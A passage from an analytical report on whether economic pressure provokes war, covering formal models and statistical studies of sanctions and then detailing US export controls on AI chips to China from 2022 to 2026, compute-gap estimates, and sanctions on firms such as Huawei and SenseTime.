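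Monteiro and Debs explain such wars by dropping the assumption that the two states divide a fixed amount. In their model, a weaker state first decides how much to invest in its economy. The stronger state, which they call the hegemon, then uses its military and economic position to take part of the gains, for example through tariffs or sanctions. Because the hegemon cannot make a binding promise to take less, the weaker state invests less than it otherwise would, and both states end up poorer. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

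An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Suppose that investing *I* produces 2√*I*. A country that can keep everything it produces invests 1 and produces 2, for a net gain of 1. In the model, a weaker state can keep only a share that matches its chance of winning a war. If that chance is 0.2, it invests just 0.04 and produces 0.4, so under peace the two countries together gain 0.36, which is 0.64 less than they could have had.

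The winner of a war would no longer face the hold-up problem and could invest the full amount. If the war costs the two sides 0.5 in total, it wastes less than the peace does, and no bargain can satisfy both. With this production formula, peace wastes (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the weaker state's later chance of winning. If *p* is 0.4, peace wastes only 0.36 and a bargain exists. War thus becomes more likely as the challenger becomes weaker, the reverse of what the two-period condition implies.

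Economic pressure can provoke war even if the challenger's power is growing. A rising state normally does better to wait, as Copeland argues against the hegemonic stability theorists. Monteiro and Debs reply that waiting is less attractive if a stronger country controls how fast the state can grow. Japan fits this case reasonably well. Its economy had risen from 15 per cent of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, but after July 1941, without oil, it could not count on further growth.

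Either state may declare war once no bargain exists, so the model does not explain why Japan rather than the United States started the war. Japan also gained on the United States during a decade of tariffs and moral embargoes, which suggests the hold-up problem was not severe until quite late. Some scholars think the Japanese were too optimistic. Monteiro and Debs accept that economic motives were only one of several causes.

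They apply the same argument to Germany, which declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor. Between 1921 and 1931 Germany received 27 billion marks in private American loans, far more than the 19.1 billion it had to pay in reparations for the First World War. American credit tightened from late 1928 and dried up after the stock market crash of 1929, and the Smoot-Hawley tariff made matters worse. By early 1933 a third of the German labour force was out of work, which helped the Nazis argue for expansion. Germany fits the argument less well than Japan does, because American banks stopped lending due to their own troubles, not because Washington was trying to hold Germany back.

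In the model, war is more likely if the weaker state has only a small sphere of influence and if few institutions restrain the stronger one. An outsider can observe both conditions, so the theory partly answers Snyder's criticism. A country with friendly suppliers is harder to coerce economically. Monteiro and Debs also argue that bodies such as the World Trade Organization keep the peace by giving a powerful member more to lose if it singles out a weaker one. An embargo that bypasses such rules may alarm countries other than its target, because it shows that the rules would not protect them either.

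### Threatened sanctions and sanctions already in force

A government can impose economic penalties now or threaten to impose them if its rival attacks. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) compares the two for Russia and Ukraine, using a model of trade and bargaining. Each country in the model knows how much war would hurt it but not how much it would hurt the other, so negotiations sometimes fail. The more consumption the two countries would lose in a war, the more likely they are to settle.

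Mayer and colleagues simulate a war, using real data for human losses, economic damage and trade disruption. The economic loss is about 31 per cent of GDP for Ukraine and 0.16 per cent for Russia. Trade between the two countries falls by 85 per cent, and their trade with other countries by 15 per cent. To set the model's remaining unknown, they assume there was no risk of war in 1995, just after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

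After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. In the model, this reduced what Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly two percentage points of consumption. It also raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points, because Ukraine had less to lose and so less reason to make concessions. The modelled probability of peace in 2021 was 94 per cent.

Mayer and colleagues then ask what would have happened if Western governments had credibly promised in 2021 to impose sanctions only after an invasion. If the promised sanctions are those adopted in 2022, the chance of peace rises to 97.5 per cent. With the wider measures of 2024, it comes close to 100 per cent. Imposing the same sanctions unconditionally slightly lowers the chance of peace, because Russia would already have lost much of its Western trade and so would lose less by going to war.

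These numbers are less certain than they look, because the estimated risk in every year depends on the assumption about 1995. The model also put the chance of war at 6 per cent shortly before an invasion, so it may have missed something important. Western governments threatened severe sanctions in the weeks before February 2022, and Russia invaded anyway. Mayer and colleagues could reply that Moscow disbelieved or underestimated the threat. If so, sanctions of the necessary size may be difficult to threaten credibly.

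Restrictions under hard-line containment are unconditional sanctions, because good behaviour does not bring relief. They can reduce the danger of preventive war by slowing the shift in power, as McCormack and Pascoe argue, and at the same time increase it by leaving both sides with less trade to lose. In the two-period example, containment that held *p*₂ at 0.5 made a bargain possible. If it also separated the two economies enough that the total cost of war fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the left side of the condition would be 1.05, and a bargain would no longer be possible.

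A government can avoid part of this problem by keeping some sanctions in reserve. If it restricts only the goods that add most to its rival's power and keeps trading in others, the rival still has something to lose by attacking. This works only if the rival believes the remaining trade is safe as long as it does not attack, and each new restriction makes that harder to believe.

### Do sanctions precede military disputes?

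Using data from 1948 to 1998, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) find in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* that military force is significantly more likely after a sanction, and that democracies are especially likely to end up in a military dispute with a country they have sanctioned.

Lektzian and Sprecher attribute the result to the signals that sanctions send. Democratic leaders face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own voters little. The target may take such sanctions as a sign of weak resolve and refuse to give way. But the leaders have committed themselves in public and will look weak if they back down, so they may turn to force.

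Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, doubts this explanation. Every sender tries to hurt the target more than itself, and targets know this, so they have little reason to read weakness into a sanction that costs the sender little. He thinks sanctions are simply an intermediate step for governments that care a great deal about an issue. These governments try the cheaper tool first and use force if it fails.

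Venteicher matched sanctions from 1971 to 2000 with militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and displays of force as well as actual fighting. Of 639 sanctions, 183 (29 per cent) led to a dispute between the same two countries within a year. When the sender had first threatened the sanction, the figure was 22 per cent, and when it had imposed the sanction without warning, 36 per cent. The comparable figure without any sanction was about 1 per cent. The pattern changed after the Cold War:

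| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions per year | 10.4 | 40.1 |
| Militarised disputes per year | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Share of sanctions followed by a dispute | 47% | 21% |
| Share of disputes preceded by a sanction | 10% | 40% |

Venteicher interprets the last row as evidence that sanctions have become a normal step toward using force. But governments imposed nearly four times as many sanctions a year in the 1990s, which may explain part of the increase, since more disputes would have followed a sanction even if the two were unrelated. The third row is more relevant to a government considering a sanction, and there the risk fell by more than half.

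The gap between 29 per cent and 1 per cent is also a poor measure of what sanctions cause, because countries impose sanctions on states they are already quarrelling with, and most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel. Venteicher's regressions, which account for distance, trade, alliances, relative power and democracy, produce much smaller effects. For the 1990s, his main estimate implies that a sanction raises the odds of a dispute in the following year by about 30 per cent, which is only just distinguishable from no effect. The estimate for 1971–1989 is similar in size but too uncertain to rule out zero. The association is much stronger for American sanctions, with the odds of a dispute nearly three times as high in the 1990s and nearly four times as high in the earlier period.

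Even these estimates may reflect selection as well as causation. Less determined targets usually give in to the threat of sanctions, so governments end up imposing them mainly on the targets most willing to resist, and those disputes were already more likely to become violent. Expectations of conflict have a similar effect. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argues that both sides consider the prospect of later conflict when they decide how to act. If governments are readier to sanction countries they expect to clash with, sanctions will precede clashes even if they do not cause any.

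By contrast, Venteicher reports that a 1997 study by Clifton Morgan and Valerie Schwebach found that sanctions were associated with less armed conflict, though the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. They also found that a large gap in military power makes conflict less likely, presumably because the weaker state gives in.

*Sanctioning violence*, which covers the years 1914 to 2000, finds that countries that had not imposed the sanctions were also more likely to start a militarised dispute with a state under sanctions. It proposes that sanctions make violence against the target more acceptable to others. A quarrel between the sender and the target cannot explain this result as easily, but the target's own behaviour might, since a state that provokes sanctions from one country may well be behaving badly towards several.

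All these studies pool many kinds of dispute, and most militarised disputes stop far short of war. States usually impose sanctions in response to a particular act, often by a much weaker country. Attempts by one great power to hold back the growth of another are rare, so the averages are weak evidence of how dangerous such an attempt would be.

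## US controls on AI chips: what they restrict and whether they are containment

The US controls on AI chips may be one of these rare attempts. They cover only a few products, but those products largely determine how much compute (processing capacity for AI) Chinese companies have. The policy has changed direction more than once since 2022, so it may have been containment in some years and closer to bargaining in others.

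### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to particular countries. It lists AI chips mainly according to their total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since late 2023 the rules have restricted any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size.

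How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how BIS reviews applications. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but considers each one under "case-by-case review" and may approve many. The government can therefore allow more chips into China by switching from the first policy to the second without moving the threshold, as it did in January 2026.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which an ordinary export law would not reach. The United States controls these chips through foreign direct product rules, which apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or machines. A Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment needs a US licence to ship an advanced chip to China, even if no part of the chip has ever been in the United States. The Commerce Department extended these rules to more foreign-made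 goods in December 2024, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

The United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, above all the advanced lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, to make it harder for Chinese companies to replace the restricted chips with their own. The equipment rules focus on factories that make "advanced-node" chips, which have the smallest and most densely packed parts. The definition that Holland & Knight (2024) reproduce includes logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the densest kinds of working memory. Factories that make older chips for cars and household appliances mostly fall outside it.

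### Tightening and loosening since 2022

The United States limited China's access to chipmaking equipment as early as 2019, according to the think tank CNAS (2025), but the wider policy dates from the autumn of 2022. In a speech that September, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment together.

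The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper on China's likely strategy, counts about 790,000 of them. In October 2023, BIS ended this workaround with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection-speed test. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the limits on equipment. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scored below the new threshold.

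In December 2024 BIS added more equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to its controls. It also put 140 organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US items. The next month, the outgoing Biden administration published two more rules. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they had evidence that it wasn't. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide and capped how much compute most countries could import. Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that one aim was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted.

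Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It blocked sales of the H20 in April but let them resume in July. In a letter, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the change "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that the summit discussions had not included Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series.

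BIS put the new policy into law on 15 January 2026 through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. By November, US records showed approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to an EconoTimes headline.

The US did not loosen every control. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. But Chinese companies could still legally rent chips that someone else owned abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that US officials had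 begun to map this practice after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Chinese technology firms rented Nvidia chips that never entered China. Companies such as Megaspeed, based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of the chips, installed them in data centres across South-East Asia and sold the computing time to the Chinese firms.

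BIS made its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), public in mid-November. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, although BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. It has four main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs one.
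- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if exporters report the transactions.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers is not a restricted one.
- BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

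Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s, at one data centre or several linked ones. A university laboratory could work within that limit, but a company training a leading model would need tens of thousands of chips.

Companies reacted before the rule appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese firms were trying to reserve foreign capacity while they still could. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached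 $2.8 million.

The rule leaves at least one large gap. A Chinese company may still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). On 12 November, a group of senators had asked the Commerce Department to deal with Chinese firms' American subsidiaries.

Congress may tighten the controls further. As of early December 2026 it was considering three bills:

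- The Remote Access Security Act would give the government clearer authority over computing that foreigners use remotely, as opposed to the shipment of chips.
- The MATCH Act aims to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of revealing whether they had been diverted, such as location checks or inspections.

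Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the last bill in March and that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. Cooper and Burke (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*) report that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill by October.

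### How large the compute gap is

Satellite photographs allow a rough comparison of the largest data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on four buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and calculated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Three of the four seemed to be running. Cottier and Bye inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales that these three held about 113,000 of its Ascend chips, with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s.

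This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the true share could be between 3 and 12 per cent. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it may not be China's largest. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

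The gap in chip production is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two differences, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. By their figures, Huawei's output equals a little over 200,000 B300s. Feith, who argues for strict controls in *AI American Dream*, cites a lower range of 62,000 to 160,000.

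These comparisons leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies already use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. By that measure, the American advantage in 2027 is about six or seven to one if the United States does not enforce its controls strictly. This is much smaller than the advantage in chip production because Chinese companies make up part of the difference with foreign chips.

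The gap in finished models is smaller still. The senators' letter cited estimates that the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the American ones. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated Chinese models as at parity in August with those of the G7 countries and their partners, rather than those of the United States alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a gap of up to nine months, partly because American laboratories are blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. A country can keep its models fairly close with much less compute if it copies methods quickly and concentrates its chips in a few laboratories, but it may still have too few chips to serve many users at once or to run large numbers of AI agents for research.

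CSIS argues that the concentration of chips matters more than the national total, since China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to keep up. It thought China could already match the largest training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, but that this would become much harder by 2030, when a leading model might need millions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly suggests that export controls may become more effective as training grows. It estimates that China would need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and would use more electricity. Electricity is easier to get than chips, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge programme of power construction could help it narrow the gap.

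### Smuggled and rented chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is over five times the power capacity of the four buildings at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more work per watt. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them.

SemiAnalysis supports its estimate partly with trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as going to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figures. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia also averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues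 value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

This is good evidence that expensive AI servers reach China through other countries, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Some servers that arrived in 2026 may have held H200s that the US government had approved, and the trade statistics do not distinguish these from smuggled chips.

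Rented compute is probably as important. Chinese firms had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to an estimate in the South China Morning Post that ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported in October 2026. The whole 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading domestic producer, equals about 750,000 H100s on Somala and Bye's figures. So China may have obtained more compute in 2026 from American chips abroad than from Huawei's new chips.

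The forecast for 2027 came before the November rule, which would remove much of this capacity if the United States enforces it. Rhodium Group has estimated what might happen under two policies. In one, the United States makes deals that let Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the controls on rental and smuggling and stops licensing the H200. The table gives American compute as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese firms.

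| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group estimates that the second policy's 2027 figure would be 6 without strict enforcement, so enforcement would double the gap. If American compute is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would get about half of their 2027 compute from renting, smuggling and licensed H200s without strict enforcement. The controls had a much smaller effect while those routes were open.

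### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

A common objection to the controls is that they push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that Chinese companies, denied American chips, found ways to make progress with fewer of them and created a parallel industry beyond American influence. The newsletter AI Central puts more of the blame on American inconsistency, arguing that Chinese planners learned from each reversal that Washington could cut off the supply again, so they kept investing even when sales resumed. China set up a $47.5 billion state fund for its chip industry in May 2024, well before Trump approved H200 sales.

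The timing supports part of this. Chinese firms had less reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia, and Huawei has become much more important to Chinese AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, connects its growth to the loss of smuggled chips, rented chips and American model outputs in the same month. But China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before October 2022. The state fund was its third of the kind, and the first dates from 2014, so only some of the investment since October 2022 can be a response to the controls.

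The objection also treats two different controls as one. Limits on chip sales increase the demand for Chinese chips, while limits on equipment reduce the number and quality of the chips China can make. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, systems that join 8,192 chips, and eventually stacked layers of circuits. Somala and Bye expect these methods to improve Huawei's products a great deal but still leave it about four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

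How long the equipment controls remain useful depends largely on when China can make its own lithography machines. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped for volume production by 2027. Somala and Bye think domestic machines are unlikely until after 2030. If Huawei did reach volume production by 2027, the controls would lose much of their value sooner than their supporters expect.

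Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the objection. If strict enforcement made Chinese chip production grow quickly, American compute would be five times China's in 2030, the same ratio as if deals had kept that production slow. So even if controls greatly sped up China's shift to its own chips, they would not reduce the American lead by 2030 any more than selling chips would have. They might reduce it more later, because China would have its own factories and American policy could no longer affect its supply. Selling chips may not prevent this either, since Beijing has been trying to do without American chips.

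The United States therefore mostly gains time from the controls, as it did from CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc. The value of that time depends on how fast AI develops, which ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats as the central question in the debate.

### Whether the United States is declining in AI

America now leads in AI. It could still be declining in Copeland's sense, but only if that lead is shrinking or is likely to shrink without the controls.

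In compute, the second condition probably holds. Under the deals with China that Rhodium Group models, the American advantage would fall from 7:1 in 2027 to between 5:1 and 3:1 in 2030. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* similarly warns that Chinese models could be close to the frontier by 2028 if the United States loosens its controls or fails to strengthen them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese laboratories, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

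But with three times China's compute, the United States is not defenseless against China, and it can slow the loss of its lead by enforcing rules it already has. This decline is too shallow and too easy to remedy to meet Copeland's conditions for major war. With strict enforcement, the United States may not have declined at all by 2030, in which case China would be the declining state.

Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI systems that can build their own successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or only continue the gradual progress of recent years. If the advantage is decisive, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, and a small loss of position now could lead to a deep decline later. American officials who expect a decisive advantage have reason to fear even a narrowing gap, but also to seek a decisive lead for its own sake, and the same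 controls would serve either purpose.

AI is also only one part of national power. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips, cloud computing and digital services. They also argue that the United States cannot match China's scale without allies. An American leader who expected China to gain in most other areas might try to hold it back in the field where the United States is strongest. That would fit Copeland's theory well, but showing that it happened requires evidence that officials reasoned this way. Sullivan's speech is not enough, because he called for the largest possible lead, which either a worried or an ambitious leader would want.

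### Applying the four tests

The four tests of containment are whether the sender fears decline, targets the rival's growth, would continue despite good behaviour, and accepts a higher risk of conflict. The evidence that the United States fears decline is mixed. BIS called the country "the global leader" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement of the November rule. The strongest warnings of a shrinking lead come from companies, senators and think tanks, and there is no public equivalent of the service chiefs' letter of 1944.

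The controls do target growth, although the government describes their purpose as narrow. BIS described the 2023 rules as covering chips "critical for military advantage", and the 2026 rule lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. These dangers are real, since the same model can help design a weapon or a medicine. But the 2026 rule also states that it will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It applies to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, whether or not they work for the army. The December 2024 rule similarly aimed to "impair the capability" to produce advanced chips, according to its official abstract.

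The exemption for recommender systems supports the government's case, because a policy meant to damage Chinese business in general would be unlikely to spare online shopping. China can also still buy most ordinary chips. However, Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that controls officials once described as narrow but strict now affect whole supply chains. The controls seem intended to hold back advanced AI in China, both civilian and military, rather than the Chinese economy as a whole.

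The third test separates the Biden and Trump policies. Neither administration published conditions for ending the controls, and a Chinese company cannot escape them by behaving well. Under Biden, the controls only became stricter. Trump then allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought any growth in Chinese compute was too dangerous. The United States still withheld its Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. This resembles the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had rejected.

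The evidence on the fourth test is thin and does not show that American leaders weighed a greater risk of war and accepted it. BIS issued the November rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so the administration was willing to anger Beijing at a delicate moment. But Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. The administration was also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end".

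The controls of 2022 to early 2025 are best described as hard-line containment of one industry. The United States was ahead, and wanted to widen its lead at least as much as it feared losing it. Since then it has kept containment for the most advanced chips and equipment while bargaining over older chips, and the November rule moved its policy back towards containment. How far this contains China, and not only Chinese AI, depends on how much of a country's future power will come from advanced AI. If AI is one useful technology among many, a delay of a few years will barely affect the balance of power between the two countries. If AI drives most economic growth and military strength, a rule about a few kinds of chip could restrict China's growth more than the American embargo of 1948 restricted the Soviet Union's.

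## Sanctions on named AI firms

A sanction on a firm can withhold almost everything from one buyer while leaving its competitors alone, whereas a chip control withholds one kind of product from every buyer in a country. China has several companies that train large AI models, so if the United States cuts one of them off, its engineers and customers can move to the others and the country may lose very little. The sanctioned firm may also buy through a subsidiary or a middleman.

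A firm can change its behaviour to get a sanction lifted, so sanctions on named firms suit a government that wants to punish conduct. They can hold back a whole country only if an industry depends on the firm, the way much of China's chip industry depends on Huawei.

### What a firm loses and how it gets off a list

BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might help spread weapons of mass destruction. The list now covers organisations involved in any activity contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). BIS will probably refuse any application to supply a listed firm with controlled items, but the listing does not freeze the firm's money or stop Americans from buying its products.

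Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which firms to list. They can add a firm by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare. Winning over every department is harder, though a firm that can fix its problem may get relief quickly. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow, an American electronics distributor, over parts found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. It let Arrow resume normal business after about ten days, according to Caixin's report *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025).

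The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". It had grown to 188 firms by June 2026, when Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree were added. Since 30 June, the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with these firms (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). Most Chinese AI companies sell nothing to the US armed forces, so they lose little directly. According to Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026), they worry more about their reputations and about tougher sanctions to follow.

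A firm can leave this list by persuading the Pentagon that it does not belong there, or by suing. In 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi sued over an earlier version of the list. The Pentagon had cited Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. A judge found this evidence too weak, and the Pentagon removed the company.

The Treasury administers the investment bans. Since 2021 it has kept a list of Chinese firms, mostly in defence and surveillance technology, whose publicly traded shares and bonds Americans may not buy. A listed firm can petition the Treasury for removal. A second rule, in force since January 2025, has no list of firms. It bars Americans from making certain investments in any Chinese company that trains AI models using more than a set amount of compute, so a company can avoid it only by staying below that limit.

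### Huawei since 2019

In 2018 the Trump administration banned the telecoms company ZTE from buying American products for violating US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The ban ended a few months later, in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

Huawei's case also began with Iran. In January 2019 US prosecutors charged Huawei with deceiving banks about its business there, which the company denied. In May BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the administration also had the broader aim of keeping Huawei's equipment out of 5G mobile networks around the world.

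The listing alone did less damage than many people expected. Huawei lost Google's apps on its new phones, which hurt sales abroad, but it had stockpiled parts and could still order chips of its own design from TSMC in Taiwan. Its revenue grew by 19 per cent in 2019. In May and August 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rules to Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped supplying it in September. In 2021 revenue fell by 29 per cent to 637 billion yuan, and the division that sold phones lost half its revenue. Part of the fall came from the sale of Huawei's Honor phone brand, which it gave up because it could not get enough components.

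The sanctions also helped the American aim on 5G. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, partly because the new chip rule made the company's future equipment harder to vet. But Huawei could still buy a good deal from the United States. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers.

In 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC in China. SMIC made the chip without the most advanced lithography machines, but ICLE cites estimates that the controls held its output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned hundreds of thousands. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, slightly below its 2020 peak. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the company arguably stronger than before, partly because it had to develop its own operating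 system. The revenue figures do not show that it is stronger, but Huawei now depends less on American suppliers, so the United States has fewer supplies left to cut off.

Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, before the listing, so the sanctions did not create this business. They made the chips harder to produce by cutting Huawei off from TSMC, while the later controls on Nvidia's chips increased demand for Ascend chips. In May 2025, BIS tried to reduce that demand by warning that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules.

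### SenseTime and Zhipu

BIS put SenseTime, a company known for facial recognition, on the Entity List in October 2019 along with 27 other organisations. It accused all 28 of taking part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021, as SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong, the Treasury added it to the investment list because its software could identify people by ethnicity. SenseTime rejected the accusations. It postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million, close to its original maximum target of $767 million. Chinese investors, some of them state-backed, had replaced the Americans.

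SenseTime also told investors that the Entity List entry covered only its Beijing subsidiary. On that reading, the rest of the group could keep buying American chips until October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

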